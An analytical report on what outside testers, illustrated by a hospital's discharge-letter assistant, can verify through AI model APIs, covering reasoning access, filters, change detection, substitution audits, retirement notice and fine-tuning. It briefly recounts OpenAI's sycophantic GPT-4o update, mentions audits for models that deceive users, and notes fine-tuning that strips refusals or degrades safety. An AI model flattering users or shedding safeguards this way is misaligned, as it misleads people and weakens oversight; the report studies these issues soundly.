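A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to a token it produced. If the API returns log-probabilities, a tester can read the 70% in the example from one run. Without them, estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 320 runs.

Log-probabilities are less useful for whole letters than for short questions with fixed answers. A letter can mention penicillin in its first paragraph, in a list of medicines or in a warning at the end, so no single token determines whether the allergy is missing. For a short question, the hospital could ask a model whether a set of notes records any drug reaction, yes or no, and send a clinician every record where the model gives "no" a probability below 99%.

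Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can also reveal details of a model's design, such as its size, which gives providers a reason to withhold them. The hospital can usually get a good enough answer from more runs, at 50 cents each. So, at least for this purpose, log-probabilities don't give the hospital anything that only the provider can supply. Offering them is good practice, but a provider that declines has not wronged the hospital.

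OpenAI restricted both settings before Anthropic did. Its first reasoning models, in 2024, fixed the temperature and returned no log-probabilities. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, let customers change the temperature or get log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off, so a tester who wanted either had to test the model in a different mode from the one most people would use. In late 2025, Google let developers change the temperature of Gemini 3 but strongly advised in its developer guide leaving it at 1, because lower values could make the model repeat itself or perform worse. Both companies have released newer models since, so testers should look up the rules for the exact model before planning a test around either setting.

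### Reasoning text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model leaves an allergy out of a letter, this text could suggest why. For example, it might include a claim that a reaction recorded in 2009 was out of date, or that the family doctor must already know about it.

Customers see less of a model's reasoning than they once did. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic began returning a summary and told customers who needed the full text, "in rare cases", to contact its sales team. From Opus 4.7 onwards, the API returns no readable reasoning unless the customer asks for the summary. Anthropic now states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summaries, which Anthropic says are a way to prevent misuse. Customers pay for all of the reasoning, whether or not they can read it.

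A tester might try to get round this by asking the model to write its reasoning into the letter. On several recent models the API may refuse this request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a "reasoning" field in the output as a common cause of refusals, so a hospital could trigger one by accident with a prompt it wrote for an older model. Anthropic allows customers to ask for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result, so the hospital could ask the model to list every drug reaction it found, with the date and author of the note. A clinician can check that list against the record, which isn't possible with private reasoning.

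A summary of the model's reasoning can leave out the one line that mattered. But even the full text would not prove why the model omitted something from its answer, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. The reasoning can suggest possible causes, which the hospital can test by changing the prompt or the notes and running the case again. It can run those tests without seeing any reasoning. Auditors looking for signs that a model intends to deceive its users have a much stronger claim to the raw text, because the reasoning is what they are investigating. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely received it.

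For the hospital, then, a summary is a reasonable substitute, and the provider owes no more than that.

### Refusals and filters

The London hospitals could not run their assistant reliably until they had dealt with a cloud filter that flagged clinical language as violent. Model providers also run their own filters, and testers are now in a better position with those than they were before.

When one of Claude's safety filters stops a request, the response indicates this and usually gives one of five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger the filters, including "beneficial life sciences work" in the biological category. A letter about a patient with an unusual infection could conceivably trigger one. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, seeing how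 a filter responded is grey-box access, so Anthropic now gives every customer a little of this access.

The label shows whether a filter or the model was responsible, which is the minimum the London team needed. It does not identify the passage that caused the trouble, and a cloud host may add another filter with its own rules. But the hospital can remove one note at a time until the request goes through.

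Testers have to look for refusals, however, because Claude's API returns them as successful responses, and Anthropic cautions that monitoring based on error rates will miss them. A filter can also stop the model partway through an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but software that keeps it could file an incomplete letter, which would omit the allergies if they come at the end. The hospital should test this case deliberately.

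A deployer can also opt in to having refused requests passed to another Claude model, and the response then includes the name of the model that answered. If filters stopped one letter in a hundred, a second model would write 20 letters each week, and testing the first model would give no information about them. The deployer can name up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose, but Anthropic's choice may change as its recommendations do. A hospital should name a model it has tested. After one refusal, later requests in the same conversation may also go straight to the substitute for about an hour, so testers should record which model wrote each letter.

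The hospital needs to know when one of these filters has acted and which model wrote the letter, though it does not need to switch the filters off, as auditors of frontier models do. Only the provider can supply this information, and doing so takes almost no effort, so a provider that runs filters without reporting their effects fails in a clear duty.

### Preserved thinking and the outside evaluator

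Some assistants work in several steps. A more elaborate letter assistant might read the notes, look up the patient's allergy list with a tool, and then write the letter. Between steps, the API sends the model's encrypted reasoning to the hospital's software, which returns it with the next request so the model can continue where it stopped.

Since 31 August 2026, Anthropic has restricted what customers can do with this encrypted reasoning, under a policy it calls "preserved thinking". Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* says the policy is meant to prevent illicit distillation, which is training a new model on another model's outputs without permission. Anthropic argues that models trained this way can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards.

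The policy has two parts. First, the API checks that nothing before a piece of reasoning has changed since the model produced it. If something has changed, the request can fail with an error, or the developer can choose to continue without that reasoning. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both from November, but only to accounts opened on or after 31 August on Opus 5.5 and some other models.

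Second, on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reasoning can be used only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. If an unlinked account sends it, the request doesn't fail, but the API drops the reasoning and answers without it. Anthropic also intends this restriction to protect privacy, which a hospital has good reason to want, since the reasoning may contain personal information that a leaked transcript should not expose.

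Suppose the assistant, running on Sonnet 5.5, omits a penicillin allergy from the letter, and the hospital sends the saved conversation to an outside evaluator. She replays the last step from her own account. The API drops the earlier reasoning, and this time the letter mentions the allergy. She may conclude that the failure was a fluke, when she has actually tested the model under different conditions. She could also see a failure that happens only because the model has lost its earlier reasoning, and wrongly attribute it to the assistant.

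Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* page for developers explains that the API's response lists the reasoning it dropped, so she could find out if she knew to check that list. She could also avoid the problem by working inside the hospital's account, or in another account in the same organisation, since Anthropic links those automatically. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have test environments in which the company under audit cannot watch or influence the tests, and an evaluator who uses the hospital's account gives up some of that independence.

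It would often be best to rerun the whole case from the beginning many times, so that no earlier reasoning is missing and the results show how often the failure occurs. The same approach works for testing what would have happened if a nursing note had been different. The old reasoning would only confuse that test, because the model based it on the original note. However, rerunning cannot reproduce one particular failure, which an investigator may want to do after a patient has been harmed.

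This hinders evaluators of longer, multi-step work, and it hinders outsiders more than deployers. On Opus 5.5, a hospital with an account from 2025 could change an early step of a saved conversation and continue with the reasoning intact, while an evaluator who opened an account in October would get an error from the same request. The simple letter assistant, which sends one request and gets one letter, is unaffected.

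Preventing unauthorised copying is a legitimate aim, and it would be unreasonable to ask Anthropic to give it up for the sake of occasional replays. But dropping reasoning without notice is harder to defend. Developers can already choose between an error and a dropped block when the earlier conversation has changed. Extending that choice to blocks dropped because of the account would reveal nothing to a copier and would spare evaluators some false conclusions. Anthropic could also let a deployer link an evaluator's account for the length of an audit.

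### What more letters can show

An API is most useful for producing many letters to check. Suppose the hospital draws 300 letters at random from its weekly output and finds no missing allergy. If each letter fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of 300 clean letters is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, that rate is about 3/300, or 1%. This is where the 3/*n* rule comes from. At 2,000 letters a week, a 1% rate would mean 20 letters with a missing allergy every week.

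If the testers had found one omission in the 300, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%, or 32 letters a week.

The hospital can learn much more from 300 letters if they all concern patients with a recorded allergy, since only about 30 of a random 300 do. The 1% limit then applies to the 200 such letters the hospital sends each week, and the possible number of dangerous letters falls from 20 a week to two. Lowering that number to one would take 600 letters about patients with allergies, or 6,000 random letters.

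The rule depends on assumptions that are easy to break. It requires 300 different patients, because running one record 300 times shows only how the assistant handles that record. It also assumes that the checkers notice every omission. If they catch only 80%, the limit for the random sample rises from 20 letters a week to 25. Software can easily compare each letter with the hospital's allergy list, but it will miss a reaction recorded only in a nursing note.

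The result applies only to patients like those in the sample, which is one reason to test on real notes, but doing so means sending them to the provider. Anthropic says it must keep Fable 5.2 data for 30 days unless it expressly agrees otherwise. A hospital whose privacy rules forbid that retention would have to test with another model or with invented notes, and a clean result on invented notes is much weaker evidence about real patients.

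Within these limits, the hospital can answer many practical questions by generating more letters. It can learn whether a new prompt is better than the old one, whether long records fail more often than short ones, whether the assistant does worse for patients whose notes are partly in another language, and how often a filter intervenes. Providers can obstruct this work by capping the number of requests. Brundage and colleagues list "crushingly low rate limits" among evaluators' practical complaints. A hospital that drafts 2,000 letters a week can probably fit in a few hundred more, but a university researcher comparing assistants across 20 hospitals may need more requests than the cap allows. Raising the cap costs the provider little if the tester pays for the requests, so the provider should raise it when asked unless it has a specific reason to refuse.

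However many letters it tests, the hospital cannot learn whether next month's model will be the same as this month's, or why a particular omission happened. Sampling is also poor at finding faults with rare triggers. For example, the model might drop an allergy only when a record contains an unusual combination of entries, found in one patient in 100,000. A test of 600 letters would then have a 0.6% chance of including such a record. The hospital writes about 104,000 letters a year, so it would see roughly one such patient a year and might never connect the cases.

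Charnock and colleagues cite research in which white-box methods uncovered dangerous behaviour that testing inputs and outputs had missed. Those studies looked for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and it is unclear whether the same methods would find a clinical omission. A hundred hospitals using the same model would together see about a hundred of these cases a year. The provider is the one company they all deal with, so if the hospitals report what they find, it is much more likely than any single hospital to notice the pattern.

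## Knowing that the system tested is the system in use

Suppose our hospital tests its assistant in March, finds no missing allergies in 600 letters, and puts it into daily use. In June the software still sends its requests to the same model name. The March result applies to the June letters only if that name still refers to the same system, and the hospital cannot check that through an API.

### What a model name refers to

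Every model name refers to a serving configuration, which is everything that shapes an answer apart from the request itself: the weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings, software and hardware. A provider can change any of these and keep the name. Testers therefore need the property that Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call *referential stability*. A name has this property over a context if it refers to the same configuration on every occasion within that context. The context may be a period of time, a region, a group of customers or some combination.

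A claim about a system is "bound" if the system's name refers to the same system throughout the context in which people want to rely on the claim. If a test result is unbound, nobody can tell whether it describes the system now in use, even if the result was correct for the system tested. Binding doesn't guarantee that a result is correct, since the clinicians who graded the test may have been careless, for example.

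How much stability a tester needs depends on what they are testing. Our hospital needs the model name to keep referring to the same system for one account on one platform, from the March test until the next one. A researcher comparing assistants across 20 hospitals needs this to hold across all the hospitals' accounts and regions.

Programmers can check that ordinary software has not changed by computing a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. The nearest equivalent for models behind an API is the snapshot, a named version that the provider says it will not change, usually with a date in its name. OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is a snapshot, whereas "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version OpenAI currently chooses. A hospital should request the snapshot, but it has to take the provider's word that nothing behind the name has changed.

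### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

For some years OpenAI's API offered a partial check by returning a code called "system_fingerprint" with each answer. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system behind the API had changed. To test how steady the code was, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, using one account and the same settings. They collected 11,600 codes for each name, or 69,600 in all.

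| Model name requested | Kind of name | Different codes seen | Share of the most common code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | General name | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | General name | 223 | 7.2% |

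They conclude that none of the six names was stable enough to support an evaluation, including the four dated snapshots.

This is less alarming for the hospital than it looks. A new code means that something in OpenAI's systems was different, but the answers may have been the same. OpenAI has never published exactly what the code covers, and it may change whenever a request goes to a different group of machines. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the codes but did not compare the answers. Their study proves that the code is useless as an identifier. But they define a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and they did not prove that the snapshots changed in any way that matters.

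Other evidence suggests that at least one of them was fairly steady. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used a sensitive statistical test to monitor 19 OpenAI endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) and found no change in any of them. One was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which they monitored from June to December 2025. It produced 129 different codes the following spring. The periods don't overlap, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but most of the codes probably reflect machinery that makes little difference to the text.

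A hospital that retested its assistant after every new code would have had to do so 129 times in two months, so the codes were not a useful alarm. OpenAI has since deprecated the field that reported them and left it out of its newer API, but testers have received nothing to replace it.

### Four different events

When a tester worries that "the model has changed", any of four things may have happened:

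- **A changed configuration:** the provider still regards the model as the same one, but has altered its hidden instructions, filters, software or training.
- **A substituted model:** the name now leads to a different model, for all requests or only some.
- **An announced retirement:** the provider sets a date after which the name will stop working.
- **A sudden withdrawal:** the name stops working with little or no warning.

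When a model is retired or withdrawn, requests to it fail, so the hospital will notice but may struggle to find time to test a replacement. A changed configuration or a substituted model can go unnoticed for months because the application still produces letters.

The best-documented case of a changed configuration is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the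 name "GPT-4o" referred in turn to the old version, the update, the update with new instructions, and the old version again. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. A provider's belief that a change is minor is therefore a poor reason not to announce it. OpenAI has since promised to announce future updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not".

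Ristea and Mavroudis write that the episode made earlier evaluations of GPT-4o invalid. Their claim is broader than OpenAI's account, which concerns ChatGPT and does not mention the dated snapshots in the API. A hospital using a snapshot may well have been unaffected. But anyone who had tested GPT-4o by typing questions into ChatGPT had results that were out of date within days, and had no way of knowing.

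### Testing for a silent change

Outsiders can test for a silent change statistically. They assume the model is unchanged, compare earlier and later outputs, and reject that assumption if the outputs differ by more than the ordinary variation between runs would explain. The test has to be cheap enough to run every day or every hour.

Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues used on OpenAI's endpoints, is a simple way to detect whether a model has changed. A program sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, because other customers' requests and the choice of hardware affect the arithmetic. The program therefore takes a set of readings at each of two times, averages each token's log-probability within each set, and measures the average gap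 between the two sets. It then repeatedly shuffles all the readings into two random groups and measures the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, the model has probably changed.

A meaningless prompt is enough to detect a change because most changes to a model alter all of its weights and so shift its response to every prompt. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training. Running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that compare the text of many answers.

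Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten companies and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models whose weights are public, which outside hosts often serve. They also found two suspected changes on the four Azure endpoints they monitored, at least one of them affecting GPT-4o. The London and Groningen hospitals both used OpenAI's models through Azure, so they could not have assumed that a model unchanged at OpenAI was also unchanged on Azure. When the researchers asked four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 were real, and the researchers' high detection threshold would have missed small changes.

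The method needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, returned any. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that doesn't need them. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. Even at a temperature of zero, tiny disturbances decide which of the two the model returns. If the model is changed even slightly, it usually starts returning the same one every time.

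A program finds such prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different answers, called border inputs. It records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then collects three more answers to each at every later check. If two tokens are equally likely, an input's three new answers will be identical by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five inputs at once in only about one check in a thousand. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, a thirtieth as much as the next-best text-only method.

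In a trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, the program found eight lasting changes. One was at Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. According to its public changelog, on 29 January 2026 Together redirected requests for a small model made by Mistral to a newer, larger model. A customer who missed the entry would have kept requesting the small model without knowing that the responses came from the larger one.

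Anthropic's newest models reject any temperature except the default, so a hospital that uses one cannot run this test as designed. It could instead use a cruder test that is closer to what it cares about, running the same 50 invented records every week, each with an allergy that the assistant has always included in its letter. At 50 cents a record, this costs $25 a week, and software can check the letters for the allergies. If a change made the assistant omit 5% of allergies, the hospital would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one omission that week, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

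The cheaper methods cannot do this, because they respond to any change. Log-probability tracking cannot tell a new model from new hardware, so an alarm is only a reason to look at the letters. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also learn to recognise the test prompts and answer them as before. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that testers publish some of their prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and keep the rest secret, replacing them from time to time.

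### Testing for a substituted model

A host can save money by quietly answering some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the one it advertises. This is hard to prove if it affects only one request in ten, and harder still because honest hosts also run the same model differently. They choose different temperatures, add hidden instructions or discourage the model from repeating itself, usually without saying so.

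*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether the model behind an API matches a genuine copy on the tester's own computer. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the API and many from the copy, scores them all, and notes where the API's answer ranks. If the models are identical, the ranks will be spread evenly. But the test also flags an honest host with unusual settings as different.

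*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to detect substitute models while ignoring differences caused by a host's ordinary settings. The program scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it. A host's settings tend to shift the scores of all its answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that stand out. The program therefore finds the temperature that centres the scores most closely on zero, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. It sets the threshold for this count by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

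An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in API charges and a few minutes on a graphics processor. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. The researchers then simulated dishonest hosts by mixing in answers from other models. With 10% of the answers substituted, the program detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitutes came from the previous release of the same model. In one such setting, it caught the substitution no more than 7% of the time, even with a quarter of the answers replaced. Zhu and colleagues' test, adapted to tolerate the same variation among honest hosts, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the two settings where Mei and colleagues compared the two tests.

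An alarm does not prove fraud. One host openly adds its own hidden instructions, and the program flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The hospital would still want to know about such instructions, since they can also affect a letter.

Both tests require the weights of the advertised model, so they work for models that anyone can download but not for GPT or Claude, whose testers depend on the company that runs the model. Ristea and Mavroudis propose cryptographic attestation, in which the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs every answer with a key tied to the exact weights and settings. Testers could then check that two answers came from the same configuration without seeing the weights. This would be the best evidence available, but it needs special hardware, a lot of engineering and a system for managing keys that does not yet exist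 for AI.

A provider can hardly owe that to every customer today. It could much more easily return a version code that changes only when someone alters the weights, the hidden instructions or the filters, not when a request goes to a different machine. The hospital would still have to trust the provider, but it would have a specific statement to hold the provider to.

### Notice before a model retires

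No snapshot lasts for ever. The minimum notice periods in the table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025: announced 11 June 2026, ends 11 December |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | gpt-5.3-chat-latest: announced 8 May 2026, ended 10 August |
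| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | computer-use-preview: announced 22 April 2026, ended 23 July |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: announced 23 November 2026, ends 22 January 2027 |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for reasons of safety or legal compliance. Anthropic has lately given close to its minimum notice. It gave 60 to 62 days in all five rounds of retirements it announced in 2026, whereas customers of Claude Opus 3 had more than six months in 2025.

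Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing the earliest date on which it might retire each current model. For Claude Opus 5.5 this is 22 September 2027, so a hospital that adopts it now can count on having it for more than nine months. After the earliest date, users can count only on the 60 days' notice. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 15 October 2026, and its users could receive notice at any time.

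A cloud host may retire a model on a different timetable from the developer's. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude, as does Google for the version it manages on its cloud, and Anthropic tells cloud customers to look up the dates that apply to them rather than wait for an email. Microsoft also publishes retirement dates for OpenAI's models on Azure, and Google does so for its Gemini models. A hospital that got its assistant from a software supplier may not know which platform to check, so the supplier has to pass the notice on.

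It would be unreasonable to expect providers to keep every snapshot available indefinitely. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic's costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps running. Short extensions are more realistic. Anthropic still offers Opus 3 through the API to people who apply, and OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

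### What a retest costs

Whether 60 days is enough depends on how long a proper retest takes. Suppose the current model leaves something important out of 2% of letters, and the hospital wants to be reasonably sure of noticing if the replacement does so in 4%. The usual formula for the number of letters to grade from each version is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

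The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.04, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 letters per version. At ten minutes a letter, clinicians would spend about 190 hours on each version and 380 hours on both.

The hospital can reduce the number of sets it needs by running both versions on the same patients' notes. Only patients for whom one version fails and the other succeeds then help to tell the versions apart. If the new model fails on every patient the old one failed on, plus an equal number of others, about 390 sets of notes are enough. If the two models' failures are independent, there is no reduction and the hospital needs 1,140. Most cases will fall in between. The hospital should generate and save the old model's letters while that model is still available.

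Even if the hospital has already graded the old version, fitting 190 hours of clinicians' time into 60 days takes about 22 hours a week, compared with about seven over six months. If the new model is worse, the hospital has to change its prompt and test again, and 60 days leaves almost no room for that.

Notice should cover at least one careful retest and one round of corrections. OpenAI's six months is comfortably enough for a hospital, but Anthropic's 60 days is too short unless the provider will sell an extension to customers who need one. In Anthropic's defence, a hospital can start retesting before the notice. Claude Opus 5.5, the recommended replacement for Opus 4.5, came out two months before Anthropic announced that Opus 4.5 would retire, so a well-organised customer could have had four months. But a hospital can't sensibly spend 190 hours on every new model in case its own is about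 to be retired.

### When a model disappears overnight

Developers sometimes cannot give notice before withdrawing a model. Late on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from supplying either model to any foreign national, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The company said it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. Access began to return on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026).

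Our hospital would have sent about 5,400 letters in those 19 days. Few hospitals probably depended on either model, since both were apparently only three days old, but the same order could have applied to a model that thousands of organisations had used for a year. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the government for acting after the models were in use, which "creates uncertainty and disruption for customers everywhere".

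No notice period would have protected those customers, because a provider cannot promise to disobey the law. But a provider can immediately tell customers what happened and which models still work. Anthropic did both, and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. When a model returns under its old name, the provider should also say whether the model has changed, because otherwise customers can't know whether the old test results still apply.

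The hospital should test a second model in advance, preferably from another company, in case an order covers everything one provider sells. Checking 600 letters from the second model would take another 100 hours. A hospital that can't spare that time should make sure its doctors can go back to writing the letters themselves.

### Urgent fixes and advance notice

Sometimes a provider has to change a model within hours. If someone discovers a prompt that defeats its safeguards, announcing the repair two weeks ahead would give attackers that long to use the prompt. Nobody would have gained if OpenAI had waited before rolling back the sycophantic GPT-4o. The hospital's patients may also benefit from a quick fix, such as one that stops the model from leaving out patients' allergies.

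A provider that makes an urgent fix may give notice afterwards instead of beforehand, but it still owes the notice. Once the fix is in place, the provider can publish when it made the change, which part it altered (weights, hidden instructions, filters or software) and whether it expects ordinary answers to differ. This gives an attacker little help, and the hospital can use it to work out which week's letters to check. Together AI's changelog shows that publishing such notices takes little effort.

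Most changes are not urgent. A provider that wants to improve the weights or hidden instructions behind a snapshot can release the improved version under a new name and let customers switch once they have tested it. If the provider changes the snapshot itself, customers can no longer rely on it to stay the same, which is what makes a snapshot useful.

Changes to hardware and serving software are harder to handle. Judging by OpenAI's fingerprint codes, they happen constantly, and a hospital that received a notice about each one would soon stop reading the notices. A provider could instead monitor its own models and publish a notice only when the outputs shift. In their 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers use log-probability tracking for this, which costs only 14 cents a year per model.

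Such monitoring would also help providers find faults they don't know about. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the cause, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin et al., 2026). A provider is far better placed than a hospital to notice such a change.

The two needs conflict when an urgent fix makes the assistant worse, for example when a new filter blocks letters about overdoses. If anyone with an account could exploit the original weakness, the provider cannot safely keep the old version running, so the hospital will have to accept the change and check its letters closely that week. If the fix addresses only tone or quality, the provider can keep both versions running for a few weeks while customers test the new one.

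## Fine-tuning access

Deployers can also change a model without having its weights, because several providers sell fine-tuning (further training on new examples) as a service. Our hospital might use this to get letters in its house style, or to try to stop the model from omitting allergies.

### What happens in a fine-tuning job

The hospital first collects examples, each pairing a prompt and a patient's notes with the letter the model should write. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The hospital then uploads the examples as a file, chooses a base model and a training method, and starts the fine-tuning job.

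Some providers screen training files for harmful content. In 2025, Microsoft stopped any job whose examples contained too much of it and told the customer which categories had caused the rejection, such as self-harm or violence. Hospital notes describe overdoses and assaults, so a job that uses them could fail for the same reason that the London team's prompts did.

In supervised fine-tuning, the software goes through each example letter token by token and adjusts the model to make each token more probable, given the notes and the letter so far. It does this by reducing the loss

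*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | notes, earlier tokens)

where *yₜ* is the letter's *t*-th token. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and a job often runs for several.

The model therefore learns to imitate the letters, including their mistakes. Suppose the hospital trains it on 1,000 old letters, of which 100 concern patients with an allergy, and doctors forgot to mention the allergy in five of those. Then 5% of the relevant examples teach the model to omit it. An allergy takes up perhaps five tokens in a letter of 800, so the loss can fall steadily while the model gets worse at mentioning the allergy, the most important detail in the letter.

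Services seldom retrain the whole model. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) explains that they typically use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) or something like it. LoRA leaves each large table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that *W*′ = *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the service trains 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many.

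Other methods suit the allergy problem better than plain imitation. In direct preference optimization, each example contains a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, so the hospital could pair a complete letter with a copy that omits the allergy. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends this method for summaries that must focus on the right things. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the hospital supplies a grader, a rule or model that scores answers. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service repeatedly samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the model to favour the higher-scoring ones. A grader could give zero to any letter that omits the recorded allergy.

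When fine-tuning ends, the hospital gets a new model name to use in its requests. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, after each epoch and keeps the last three. It then tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harm, including self-harm and illicit advice. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the hospital which category it failed.

The hospital does not receive the trained weights, the test prompts or much detail about the training. In *Which fine tuning algorithms are offered?*, a developer asked OpenAI whether it retrains the whole model or only part of it, because full retraining might cause the model to lose abilities it had before. A tester could reasonably want to know this, and OpenAI could answer in one sentence.

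### Adapting an application and testing one

Most customers fine-tune a model to improve an application. Evaluators do it for other reasons, such as finding out what the model can be made to do. An auditor can train away a model's refusals with a few examples and then test its capabilities. Charnock and colleagues warn that the results, if leaked, could reveal ways around a model's safeguards.

The hospital does not need fine-tuning access, because its patients and doctors cannot retrain the model. Applications that let their customers train the model are the exception. If Epic offered that to hospitals, its testers should train the model on realistic letters and check for failures, but the ordinary fine-tuning service would be enough for that.

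Fine-tuning can also produce a specialised grader. Suppose the hospital trains a small model to compare letters with notes, and it catches 95% of missing allergies but also flags 2% of complete letters. If six letters in 600 omit an allergy, the grader will flag about 18. Clinicians can read those in three hours, compared with 100 hours for all 600. The hospital can measure the 95% by deleting the allergy from letters known to be complete and checking what share the grader flags.

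This would be very useful, but the hospital doesn't have to get it from the provider. It can prompt an existing model to act as the grader, or train an open model on its own computers. A grader from a different company may be safer, because it is less likely to miss the same things as the model that wrote the letter. An ordinary application evaluator therefore has no claim to fine-tuning access until a deployer has tuned a model that someone has to test.

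### Why a tuned model needs fresh tests

The March test and the provider's safety results both describe the model before it was trained on letters. That training can change how the model handles any input, including inputs that look nothing like the letters.

Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023, when they showed that harmless training data could weaken the safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, both now long obsolete. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several later studies in which about 100 harmless examples did severe damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues, who picked out ordinary examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations. They found that training on these examples, which a filter for harmful text would not catch, degraded safety.

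Recent medical results are more relevant to the hospital. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) used three-turn conversations in Japanese to try to draw unsafe medical answers from models, and compared two medically tuned models with their Qwen3 base models. After tuning, the smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several such pairs and found no significant safety benefit from medical tuning overall. UltraMedical was safer than its base model, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Tuning evidently need not make a model less safe, but whoever does it has to design it with safety in mind.

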